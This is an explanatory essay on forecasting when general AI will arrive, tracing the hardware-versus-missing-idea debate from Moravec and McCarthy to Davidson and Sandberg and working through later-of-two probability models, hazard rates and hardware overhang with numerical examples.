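# Forecasting general AI when both a missing idea and enough compute are required

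## Two views of what general AI is waiting for

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Forecasts of its arrival have long differed by decades, and much of the spread comes from disagreement about what is holding it up. One school thinks the field has lacked computing power, so its members estimate how much a human-level machine needs and when that much will become affordable. The other school thinks the field lacks an idea, and nobody can predict from chip prices when someone will have it.

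Both views may be right. If general AI needs both a missing idea and a great deal of computing, its date depends on how the two requirements combine, which a forecaster can express as a probability model. The debate behind such models is about fifty years old, and most of their components appeared early in it.

### The hardware argument

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a shortage of processing power as one reason for AI's disappointing progress. He estimated that the human visual system applies ten thousand simple operations, such as filtering out a local average, to a million-pixel image every second. A PDP-10, a common laboratory computer of the time, took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to an image of that size. By this estimate the visual system was 1.6 million times faster, and Moravec thought electronics could close a gap of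 about that size in a decade.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) later recalculated the brain's computing power from the retina's. Robot vision programs need about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do what a retina does, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put the brain's power at 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s. He attributed the field's slow start to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI laboratories kept moving to cheaper machines, and the power behind a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. After 1990 that power doubled every year, and programs began to read text and robots to drive across country.

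Several other writers made similar arguments, and Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, set out the common form: computers with the power of a human brain will be cheap by, say, 2040; cheap brain-level computers will lead to human-level AI within 30 years; so human-level AI will arrive by 2070. (In the conference paper behind the post, Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), the software takes two decades and the date is before 2060.) The claim about prices extrapolates a measurable trend. No such trend supports the claim that software will follow within a fixed number of years, and critics have usually focused on that claim.

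Two supposed adherents of the hardware argument were less confident that software would follow promptly. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected false starts and experimentation, and so thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, priced the hardware equivalent of a human brain at ten million dollars and assumed that the price would halve about every four years, which gives roughly $300,000 by 2005. But he also wanted a general theory of problem solving that covered how to learn and how to devise and test new concepts. He thought this theory was the "most critical bottleneck" and might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. After that, he allowed five to ten years for machines that improve themselves and read English, and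 a few more for human-level problem solving. His paper is a standard citation for the hardware argument, but its forecast requires both the hardware and the theory.

### Knowing what to do with the hardware

The standard objection is that having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to make it think. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, raised it in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (McCarthy, 1976), his notes on Moravec's first essay. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would give human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He suspected that existing computers would do if programmed well enough, but allowed that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's million-fold increase. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, still thought the computers of the 1970s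 fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that most researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

Others argued from the history of software. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), on the website Edge, that programming techniques had not kept up with chips. His new laptop was faster in every respect than the one he had owned ten years before, but it took all night to index files, which the old one had done in an hour. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that the history of AI showed the biggest bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and he concluded that hardware trends are a poor guide to when general AI will arrive.

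Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, granted that "the hardware is sufficient" can sound plausible for reasoning but thought it preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, enough to overwhelm any computer built by then. This is a good reply to McCarthy's belief that the machines of the 1970s were fast enough. It does not answer the milder position of Wlodzislaw Duch, a commentator on the 1998 paper, who held that speed and the proper structure of the machine are both necessary.

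The economist Robin Hanson most strongly challenged the link between hardware and AI progress. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) noted that Moravec's successes (chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting) came from areas that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processor speed was the limit there. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, and progress on such problems has no particular reason to follow hardware. He also asked why, if computing power per researcher sets the pace, we shouldn't fire most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

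Moravec answered with a small model. He assumed that full AI takes 100 million MIPS, that $100,000 buys 100 MIPS in year 1, and that the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers, each with a $100,000 machine, would have enough power in year 20, since a million-fold gain takes twenty doublings. Dismissing seven-eighths of them and spending the savings on hardware would give each of the remaining 125 eight times the power, so the machines would be ready in year 17. But those 125 would have to make in 17 years all the discoveries that a thousand would have made in 20. With only ten researchers, the hardware would be ready in year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then.

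This model includes both requirements but gives numbers only for the hardware. Hanson replied that it needed a production function, a rule that gives the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and amount of computing. He pointed out that without some penalty for crowding in many researchers at once, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware becomes cheap.

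### Separate dates for hardware and software

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the two requirements separately. His hardware estimate ranged from 10^14 operations per second, which was Moravec's figure, to 10^17, which assumed that a programmer would have to simulate every neuron individually. If processor speed kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024, and AI researchers might wait up to a decade more for machines of their own. For software, he relied on neuroscience and made a "wild guess" that learning the brain's basic principles would take fifteen years, which gave a date of about 2012.

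The philosopher Nick Bostrom kept adding postscripts, which makes the paper an unusually good record of how such a forecast ages. In October 2005 he noted that the fastest supercomputer had passed 10^14, on schedule, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In March 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50%. (His target, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, is higher than general AI.)

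The predicted hardware arrived without general AI, but that doesn't prove the critics right. If the true requirement was 10^17 or more, a computer with 10^14 would have been insufficient whether or not an idea was missing. While the hardware is too small, the absence of general AI doesn't reveal whether the forecast underestimated the hardware needed or an idea is missing.

### The two camps now

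Present-day forecasts of the first kind rest on *compute*, the amount of computation used. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe "compute-centric" models as projections from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computing used to train AI systems, with central estimates in the 2030s. The best known is in a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. People in this camp usually see some value in new ideas, and tend to expect them to arrive steadily enough for a trend line to account for them. Some, like Samuel Albanie, came to the view through their own work. In *Reflections on 2025*, he recalls how a simple system with far more compute outperformed the network designs he had spent months crafting. He traces what he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything" back to Moravec's 1976 essay.

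The other camp waits for a *missing idea*, an undiscovered insight without which no affordable amount of compute gives general AI. Its members can accept every trend in the compute forecasts and still deny that those trends lead to general AI. McCarthy declined to give a date. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Forecasts like his are wide because there is so little to extrapolate from, and readers can easily mistake that uncertainty for a prediction that general AI will arrive late.

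### Compute, dates and hazard rates

Moravec and Bostrom estimated a speed, the number of operations per second that a machine would need to run a mind. Modern forecasts more often estimate a total number of floating point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have decimal places. The most important total is for a *training run*, in which developers feed data to a neural network and a program adjusts the network's internal numbers until it performs well. A computer that does 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^7 seconds, about four months, performs 10^22 FLOP. Training a network can require far more powerful machines than using it. In 1998 Moravec already imagined supercomputers at the factory with a thousand times the power of the computer inside each robot.

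The *compute threshold* is the amount of compute that is enough for general AI once the needed ideas are known. This threshold can be very different for the same goal, depending on which ideas are used.

A forecaster who is unsure when general AI will arrive can assign a probability to each possible year, and perhaps some probability to "never". This is a probability distribution over dates, and its median is the year by which the probabilities add up to one half. Bostrom's "under 50% by 2033" and Chalmers's "over one-half before 2100" each describe such a distribution at only one date.

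The natural way to build the distribution for an idea is to use a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If an old boiler has a 5% chance of breaking down in any year, however long it has already lasted, its chance of surviving *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 13 years and 49% after 14. The median wait is therefore about 14 years. The average is longer, 20 years, because a few boilers last a very long time. With a constant hazard, the time already waited does not help predict the time remaining, so a boiler that has survived 14 years has a median of about 14 more to go.

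The *discovery hazard* is the same quantity for the missing idea. It makes McCarthy's conclusion somewhat less discouraging, because people can give odds on a discovery even if nobody can name its year, just as insurers price breakdowns they cannot foresee. But insurers have records of thousands of boilers to work from, and no such record exists for the missing idea, if there is one.

### What counts as general AI

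A forecast date for general AI means little unless the forecaster defines general AI. In one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Sarma and colleagues define general AI as a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Google DeepMind's safety researchers set the bar at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

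The wording matters more now than when every machine fell far short of every definition. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) traces results from the bar exam in March 2023 to gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and new proofs co-authored by AI the same year. The strongest models of late 2026 prove theorems that had been open for decades and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

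People disagree about whether general AI still needs a missing idea. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), the DeepMind researchers with the 99th-percentile bar, saw no fundamental blocker in the current paradigm that would limit AI to human level, and thought very powerful systems plausible by 2030. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A joint model therefore has to allow for the possibility that the required idea has already been found.

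### Three ways to join the requirements

The simplest joint model has separate waits for the idea and the compute, and general AI arrives when the later one ends. With Moravec's 125 researchers, for example, the machines will be ready in year 17, but if the discoveries take until year 25, general AI will arrive in year 25.

But the wait for the missing idea may depend on compute. In 1976 Moravec expected that more processing power would let researchers test and compare schemes that were then impractical, and that the results would suggest better ones. Bostrom likewise counted more powerful hardware among the tools that would speed up neuroscience. In a model that includes this dependence, the discovery hazard rises as compute becomes cheaper. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes a related link, treating compute for experiments as one of the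 two inputs that drive software progress.

Ideas can also lower the compute threshold. Bostrom's two hardware figures differ by a factor of a thousand, largely because they assume different levels of knowledge. A programmer who knows how to replace a module of a thousand neurons with something simpler needs far less computing than one who must simulate each neuron. Such an idea makes general AI cheaper, while a missing idea makes it possible, but this distinction depends on the price of computing. If an idea cuts the computing required from an amount nobody can afford to one somebody can, it counts as a missing idea today, but it may stop counting as one when chips get cheap enough to do without it.

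## Waiting for the later of two arrivals

Suppose someone finds the missing idea at a date T_idea, and affordable compute passes the compute threshold at a date T_compute. In a *later-of-two model*, general AI arrives when the second of these events happens:

T = max(T_idea, T_compute)

The model leaves out the time people need to turn the idea and the compute into a working system. Solomonoff allowed several years for this. A forecaster can add an estimate of this delay to the model's result.

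Write F_idea(t) for the chance that someone finds the idea within t years, and F_compute(t) for the chance that compute passes the threshold within t years. General AI arrives within t years only if both things happen. If the two waits are independent, so that learning the date of one would not change anyone's odds on the other, the chances multiply:

F(t) = F_idea(t) × F_compute(t)

The product can't be larger than either factor, so the joint median can't be earlier than either separate median, and it is usually later than both.

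Reliability engineers use the same rule. A building with a spare boiler loses its heating only once both boilers have broken down, and *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) gives the product formula for such "parallel" systems. If the building needs both boilers, it loses its heating at the first breakdown, and the combined hazard is the sum of the two boilers' hazards. The hazard for the later of two events is not that sum, and it changes over time even if each separate hazard is constant.

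### A hazard that starts at zero

The hazard of the joint arrival follows from the product. Let f_idea and f_compute be the rates at which the two cumulative chances grow. Then the joint chance grows at the rate

f(t) = f_idea(t) × F_compute(t) + f_compute(t) × F_idea(t)

The left-hand product covers the cases in which someone finds the idea when the compute is already there. The right-hand product covers the cases in which compute passes the threshold when the idea is already known. Dividing by the chance that general AI has not arrived yet gives the hazard:

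h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

If neither requirement is met today, F_idea and F_compute both start at zero, so the hazard also starts at zero, however likely a discovery is. For general AI to arrive within the next year, both requirements would have to be met in that time. The hazard then rises because it becomes more likely that one requirement has been met and only the other remains.

The joint hazard starts at zero only under that assumption about today, which many forecasters would reject. AI Impacts (2017), a project that studies AI forecasts, gave a 30% chance that "human-level hardware" already existed, meaning hardware that matches the brain's computations per second at a similar cost. Suppose a forecaster takes this as the chance that compute already suffices and puts the discovery hazard at 5% a year. The joint hazard then starts at 30% of 5%, or 1.5% a year.

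### An example with numbers

Several examples below use the same simple case. The discovery hazard is a constant 5% a year. The compute threshold is certain to be crossed within the next 20 years, and is equally likely to be crossed at any time in that period. A forecaster might reach this view about compute by expecting affordable compute to grow tenfold every four years, and by thinking the threshold equally likely to lie anywhere within the next five orders of magnitude.

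With time running continuously, the chance that the idea is still missing after t years is e^(−0.05t), where e is about 2.718. (The boiler's yearly version, 0.95 multiplied by itself t times, gives almost the same figures.) So for the first 20 years

F(t) = (1 − e^(−0.05t)) × t/20

and after that F(t) is just 1 − e^(−0.05t), because the compute is there and only the idea is outstanding.

| Years from now | Idea found | Compute suffices | General AI | Hazard per year |
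|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 25% | 6% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 39% | 50% | 20% | 4.3% |
| 15 | 53% | 75% | 40% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 63% | 100% | 63% | 13.6%, then 5% |
| 30 | 78% | 100% | 78% | 5% |

The median wait is 10 years for the compute and about 14 years for the idea, and the median wait until both have arrived is about 17 years. Using the later of the two separate medians as the forecast would give a date about three years too early, because the compute is late in many of the cases where the idea comes early.

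The difference is much larger near the start. In the first year, each requirement alone has about a 5% chance of being met, but the chance that both are met is about 0.25%. The joint chance is 6% within five years, and within ten years it is half the chance of finding the idea alone.

The hazard passes 5% a little after year 11 and keeps climbing until year 20, even though the idea never has more than a 5% chance of arriving in any year, because the compute can also be the last requirement to arrive. By year 19 there is a good chance that the idea has already been published, and if the compute is still missing, it must arrive within a year. After year 20 only the idea can be missing, so the hazard drops back to 5%. The sharp peak is specific to the 20-year deadline. If the compute also had a constant hazard, say 10% a year, the joint hazard would start at zero and eventually settle at 5%,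 the smaller of the two, because after a long wait the slower requirement is almost always the one still missing.

### An early tool that multiplied the chances

Forecasters have used the product rule since at least 2009, when Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues introduced The Uncertain Future in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. This web application asked users for separate probability distributions and combined them into one forecast. Users estimated how long Moore's law would last, how much computation a model of the brain would take, and how likely it was that a nuclear war or another disruption would interrupt research.

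The project's notes, *A5 Math*, set out the calculation for AI that copies the brain. The chance of having it in 2030 is the chance that AI is possible in principle, times the chance of enough hardware that year, times the chance of enough knowledge of the brain that year. Hardware is sufficient when computing power per dollar, multiplied by the budget of the best-funded project, exceeds the computing power the brain model needs. Each of these three quantities has its own distribution. The user picks a distribution for the date when there is enough knowledge of the brain, measured from 1950.

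The first of the three factors is not part of the basic later-of-two model and, unlike the other two, doesn't grow with time. A user who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI is possible gets a curve that levels off at 80%. In the running example, this factor lowers the ten-year chance from 20% to 16% and moves the median from about 17 years to about 20.

Rayhawk and colleagues hoped that separate entries for each component would help people who disagree about AI identify which component they disagree about. They also noticed that, for many users, the story they thought most likely had less than half of their own probability once the tool compounded their uncertainty about each part.

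### When the two waits are linked

Multiplying the probabilities is only right if the two arrival times are independent. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the independence assumption first among the model's inaccuracies. For example, researchers would need both more hardware and more neuroscience if it turned out that a working brain model must copy individual neurons, and less of both if a coarse copy were enough.

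The same entry gives two more general reasons for a link. Society may have an underlying rate of progress that nobody knows, in which case the technologies will all arrive sooner than expected or all arrive later. And a person who is too optimistic about one technology is probably too optimistic about the rest. This second link comes from the forecaster's bias rather than from the research itself, but it matters as much for the forecast, because the probabilities describe what the forecaster knows.

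Funding can make the two waits change together or in opposite directions. A boom shortens both by paying for chips and researchers, and a war or financial crash lengthens both. But with a fixed budget, spending more on chips leaves less for researchers. In Moravec's reply to Hanson, the smaller research staff got its machines three years sooner but would presumably have made its discoveries later. The same tradeoff applies to talent, since an engineer who spends a decade building larger clusters isn't looking for the missing idea.

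How far can such links move the answer? Even a forecaster who knows nothing about them can put limits on it. Both events can't be more likely than either one alone, so F(t) is at most the smaller of the two chances. For the other limit, consider how things can go wrong. At least one requirement is missing with a probability no greater than the two chances of failure added together, (1 − F_idea) + (1 − F_compute). Subtracting that from 1 gives the lower bound, which can't go below zero:

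max(0, F_idea + F_compute − 1) ≤ F ≤ min(F_idea, F_compute)

At year 10 in the example, the idea is missing with probability 61% and the compute with probability 50%. These add up to more than 100%, so at least one could be missing in every case, and the lower bound on the probability that both have arrived is 0. The upper bound is 39%, the probability that the idea has arrived. Multiplying the two arrival probabilities gives 20%, about halfway between the bounds, but this assumes that the arrivals are independent.

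The upper bound holds if the two waits are perfectly aligned, so that the idea comes soon in the same worlds where compute comes soon. The lower bound holds if they are perfectly opposed, in which case general AI can't arrive until a little after year 11. The median is about 14 years with perfect alignment and about 18 with perfect opposition, so assuming independence has a fairly small effect on the median in this example. But independence is the most important assumption in the model for estimating the chance of general AI within a decade, which is zero under perfect opposition.

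Realistic links probably fall well short of these extremes. Suppose progress in general is equally likely to be fast or slow. Fast progress multiplies both ten-year chances by 1.5, to 59% for the idea and 75% for the compute, and slow progress halves them, to 20% and 25%. The averages are still 39% and 50%, but the joint chance is now the average of 59% × 75% and 20% × 25%, which is about 25%. That is five percentage points higher than if the two arrivals were independent.

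### Learning from ten years without general AI

If ten years pass and general AI has not arrived, what should the forecaster in the example believe about the two requirements? At year 10 there were four possibilities:

| | Idea found | Idea missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute suffices | 20% | 30% |
| Compute falls short | 20% | 30% |

The absence of general AI rules out only the upper left cell. The other three add up to 80%, so the forecaster has to scale them up to total 100%. The chance that compute suffices falls from 50% to 30 out of 80, or about 38%, and the chance that the idea has been found falls from 39% to about 25%. Knowing that general AI hasn't arrived makes each requirement look further off, because either one could be missing.

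In general, if c is the chance that compute suffices and p the chance that the idea is known, both judged without looking at whether general AI exists, the revised chance for compute is

c(1 − p) / (1 − cp)

How much a forecaster can learn about compute from the absence of general AI therefore depends on p, the probability that all the necessary ideas are known. If p is 0, general AI would be absent however much compute there was, so its absence is no evidence about compute. If p is 1, the absence means that compute falls short. Starting from AI Impacts' 30% estimate that compute is sufficient, a p of 10% lowers it to about 28%, and a p of 40% lowers it to about 20%. This assumes that the 30% came only from comparing hardware with brains. If it already allowed for the absence of human-level AI, revising it again would count that absence twice.

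The absence of general AI also makes the two requirements dependent, even if they were independent before. If the forecaster now learns for certain that compute suffices, only the upper right cell is left, so the chance that the idea is missing rises from about 75% to 100%. Weaker evidence has a weaker effect in the same direction. Suppose a measurement is four times as likely if compute suffices as if it falls short. It would raise the chance that compute suffices from 38% to 71%, and the chance that the idea is missing from about 75% to 89%.

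Before the ten years are up, good news about hardware only brings general AI closer. Afterwards, it also makes a missing idea a better explanation for why general AI hasn't arrived. Bostrom's forecast is a small example. Once supercomputers had passed his low estimate of the hardware needed without general AI arriving, anyone who trusted that estimate had to put more weight on a missing idea. Those who thought the ideas of the day were enough had to put more weight on his higher estimate.

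Unlike in the boiler example, the expected remaining wait also changes as time passes. In the joint example the median wait is 17 years at the start. If general AI has not arrived by year 10, the median remaining wait is only about 9 years, because the compute is now much closer. If it still has not arrived by year 20, the compute is certainly there and the idea is certainly missing, so the median remaining wait rises to 14 years.

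### Davidson's model with several requirements

The fullest published treatment of arrival as a set of separate requirements is by the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, asked what someone should believe who had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort was going into AI each year and that general AI did not exist yet. (His target is general AI that costs no more than a human doing the same work.)

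Davidson's basic model has a single requirement and treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts with a *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year, and lowers the estimate after every failure. Davidson's central choice is 1/300. With his usual setting for the speed of learning, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(300 + n), so by the end of 2020, after 64 failures, it had fallen to 1/364. That gives about a 4% chance of general AI by 2036. The forecaster also chooses the speed of learning. Epoch AI's guide to the report, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), has an example that starts from 1/100. After a hundred failures, an open-minded forecaster would be at 1/200 and one with firmer initial views at 1/110.

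Unlike the known, constant 5% in the running example, this hazard falls over time because long failure is evidence that the problem is hard. The basic model therefore makes 1957 the single most likely year for general AI. Davidson found this unrealistic, since he thought the chance was clearly larger in 1970 than in 1957.

His *conjunctive* extension fixes this by requiring several achievements, or conjuncts. These might be capabilities, such as human-level vision and human-level planning, or breakthroughs. The conjuncts are independent and have the same first-trial probability and start date, so the chance of achieving all of them within N years is the chance of achieving one, raised to the power of the number of conjuncts. This is the later-of-two formula extended to more factors, with all factors equal.

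He had settled on roughly a 25% chance of general AI in the first hundred years of trying, and he thought this figure already allowed for the difficulty of needing several things. So he kept it fixed as he added requirements, and made each requirement easier to meet. A single requirement has a first-trial probability of 1/300. With two requirements, each has a probability of 1/100, with five it is 1/30, and with ten it is 1/17.

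With two conjuncts, the chance that both are met in the first year is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in ten thousand, compared with one in 300 for a single requirement. With ten conjuncts, it is about one in two trillion. But the yearly chances must add up to the same 25% by year 100, so lower chances in the early years must be offset by higher chances later. The yearly chance with several conjuncts overtakes that of the single-requirement model after 25 to 50 years, even with a thousand conjuncts. With two, this happens around year 33, or about 1989.

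By 2020 the overtaking was long past, so a forecaster who switches to several requirements gets a higher chance of general AI by 2036, rising from 4.2% with one requirement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. In the running example, by contrast, adding the compute requirement halved the ten-year chance. The results differ because the example adds a requirement and leaves the discovery hazard alone, while Davidson adds requirements and adjusts the rest to keep the hundred-year figure. "General AI needs one more thing" is therefore a reason for a later forecast only if the forecaster hadn't already accounted for it. If the forecaster instead fixes a low enough chance over 500 years, adding requirements can reduce the near-term chance.

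The adjustment is small partly because he infers little from the absence of general AI. He conditions only on at least one conjunct being unmet, just as the absence of general AI ruled out only one cell in the four-cell table above. He does this because the report is meant to avoid judgments about how far the field has come. His model therefore allows for the possibility that only one conjunct remains unmet.

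Knowing that specific requirements are still unmet can lower the forecast drastically. In an appendix, Davidson gives every conjunct a generous first-trial probability of one half and supposes that a certain number are known to remain after 64 years of trying. The chance of general AI by 2036 is 20% if one remains, 4% if two remain and 0.8% if three remain. By 2120, the chances are 61%, 37% and 22%. The effect is milder in the running example. If all that is known at year 10 is that general AI has not arrived, the chance that it arrives in the next five years is about 25%. If the forecaster knows that both the idea and the compute are still missing, the chance is about 11%.

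The appendix figures do not depend on how many requirements there were at the start. If there were a thousand and researchers have met 997 of them, the model still treats the last three as hard, unrelated problems and gives a 0.8% chance that all three will be met by 2036. A person who had watched 997 successes would surely conclude that the field was good at meeting such requirements. Davidson uses this example to show how aggressive the independence assumption is. The waits in his model are independent in a strong sense, since even the difficulty of one requirement carries no information about the difficulty of another.

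That assumption is easier to defend for an idea and a quantity of compute than for two ideas, because watching chip prices fall for decades teaches a forecaster little about how hard an undiscovered insight will be to find. Identical conjuncts are also a poor model of this pair, because a forecaster can extrapolate compute from the record of chip prices but can't extrapolate the idea. The conjunctive model fits best inside F_idea, for someone who thinks several ideas are missing. The discovery hazard would then start near zero and rise, and the joint forecast would put even less probability on the early years.

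## Which requirement is met last, and how much compute is then to spare

In a later-of-two model, the *binding requirement* is the one met last, which sets the date. If that is the idea, cheaper chips would not have brought general AI any sooner. Compute also keeps growing until the idea comes, so by then there is more than general AI needs.

### How often the idea comes last

For the idea to come last, compute must pass the threshold at some date t while the idea is still missing. If the two waits are independent, the chance of this is the rate at which compute crosses at t, multiplied by the chance that nobody has found the idea by then. Adding up over all dates gives

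P(T_idea > T_compute) = ∫ f_compute(t) × [1 − F_idea(t)] dt

In the running example, with its 5% discovery hazard and a compute threshold equally likely to fall at any time in the next 20 years, this becomes

P = (1/20) × ∫ e^(−0.05t) dt, from t = 0 to 20, = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

Compute is the last requirement met in the other 37% of cases. (The chance of finding the idea within 20 years is also 63%, but only because 5% times 20 happens to equal 1.) These shares depend heavily on the discovery hazard. The idea comes last 82% of the time at a hazard of 2% a year, but only 43% of the time at 10% a year.

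These percentages also show how much sooner general AI would arrive if either requirement were met earlier. Getting the compute slightly sooner helps only in the cases where compute comes last. If compute came a month earlier in every case, general AI would arrive about 11 days earlier on average. If the idea came a month earlier, general AI would arrive about 19 days earlier on average.

General AI arrives after 13 years on average when compute is the last requirement met, and after 28 years when the idea is last. Compute is last in 58% of the cases where general AI arrives within 20 years.

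The results also depend on how the wait for the idea is related to the wait for enough compute. If the two waits are perfectly aligned, the idea always comes last, but on average only 10 years after the compute. If they are perfectly opposed, the idea comes last in 57% of cases, and in those cases it arrives an average of 26 years after the compute.

### How much compute a late idea would find

The discovery hazard in the example is constant, so if the idea is still missing when compute crosses the threshold, the mean further wait is 20 years and the median about 14, regardless of when that happens.

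*Spare compute* is the compute available beyond the threshold when the idea arrives. It is commonly called hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time someone develops the software. But the term is ambiguous. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that when its author asked friends what it meant, the most common answer was that the hardware for human-level AI already exists.

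At the growth rate in the running example, tenfold every four years, a 20-year wait leaves five orders of magnitude to spare. AI developers have been growing much faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth of OpenAI's computing power at about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Fourfold growth adds 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so if it continued throughout a 20-year wait, it would leave 12 orders of magnitude. The median wait would leave about eight. (Averaging the multiples themselves is no use. Compute grows faster than 5% a year, so the rare, very long waits contribute such enormous multiples that the average is infinite.)

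Nobody could pay for training compute to grow by 12 orders of magnitude in 20 years. Epoch AI found that most of the growth since 2010 has come from higher spending, while chips have improved much more slowly. According to its *Trends in AI*, the performance that a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023, which over 20 years would give about 3.5 orders of magnitude. The other 8.5 would require spending to grow about 2.7-fold every year. The industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product, so at that pace it would exceed today's world product within five years. Fortune (2024) reported a warning from Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, that by around the mid-2030s the hardware to train a single frontier model could in theory cost more than the US gross domestic product. Developers have also been training each model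 for longer, which has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach nine months, because longer runs would not make economic sense.

Epoch AI thinks fourfold growth in compute can outlast the next few years only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. General AI is the most obvious cause of such an acceleration, but it can't exist while the idea is missing. A forecaster who expects a long wait for the idea should therefore expect compute to grow more slowly. If yearly spending on new chips stayed flat and chips kept improving at the recent rate, a given budget would buy about 3,000 times as much compute after a 20-year wait, and about 250 times as much after the median wait. If growth slowed before compute reached the threshold, compute would also reach it later, and so would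 more often be the last requirement met.

All these figures assume that the new idea runs well on existing chips. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) raises the possibility that the next breakthrough will need a different combination of hardware, software and algorithm. If chips specialised for today's neural networks ran the new algorithm a thousand times less efficiently, the surplus would be a thousand times smaller until someone built chips that suited it.

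### Sandberg's model of brain emulation

The fullest published model of this kind covers whole brain emulation, one route to general AI, in which researchers scan a human brain and turn the scan into a program that works as the brain does. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) takes the arrival date to be when the last of three requirements is met, in computing, scanning and neuroscience. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) still divides the field similarly, into brain activity, brain structure, and the methods and hardware for emulation.

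A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. For computing, Sandberg drew the level of detail that an emulation needs from a distribution centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, and converted it into a required speed. He then drew a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every order of magnitude equally likely, and a future path for computing power per dollar. The hardware is available once the budget buys enough computing power to run one emulation in real time. He generated the paths by resampling Koh and Magee's historical record and fitting an S-shaped curve to each sample, so growth eventually levels off. By 2100, the middle 90% of paths range from about 10^9 to 10^46 MIPS per dollar.

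For scanning and neuroscience, he assumed that serious research would begin within the next 30 years. Scanning is mostly engineering, so he gave it about a decade from then, with a standard deviation of ten years. For neuroscience he used a standard deviation of 30 years. He doubted that anyone could do much better, because researchers wouldn't know which past projects were comparable until they learned what kind of problem they had. The completion dates for scanning and neuroscience are partly correlated because both depend on the same starting date.

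Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. In the runs where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Older hardware data from the economist William Nordhaus reversed that order. Hardware came last in 32% of runs, scanning in 17% and neuroscience in 51%, although the median moved only to 2059. Much of the reversal comes from runs that dropped out because computing power levelled off before any project could afford an emulation. This happened in 51% of the Nordhaus runs and 20% of the other runs. The Nordhaus percentages must leave these failures out, since hardware would otherwise account for at least 51%. If the main results also leave them out, counting the failures as cases where hardware is the obstacle raises hardware's share to about 65% of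 the main runs and 67% of the Nordhaus runs.

The failures result from the S-shaped curve. Robin Hanson, whom Sandberg thanks for encouraging the model, objected to the curve. He could accept physical limits and slower progress, but found it very hard to believe that the cost of computing would soon permanently stop falling, at a level far above the cost of biological brains, which are probably far from optimal themselves. In the version he read, costs approached this floor by about 2040. He also complained that budgets never grow in the model, which seemed to imply an end to economic growth.

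In a later version of the paper, Sandberg grants that a rich enough civilisation might go on buying more computing, and tries a plain exponential curve with no floor. Every run then gets enough hardware eventually, but the median date slips to 2115 and hardware usually comes last. The exponential follows the long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000, so it rises more slowly in the decades that matter. Sandberg notes that a steeper exponential would have the opposite effect, with scanning and neuroscience determining the date more often. Someone who accepts Hanson's objection must still choose a growth rate, and that choice largely determines which requirement is met last.

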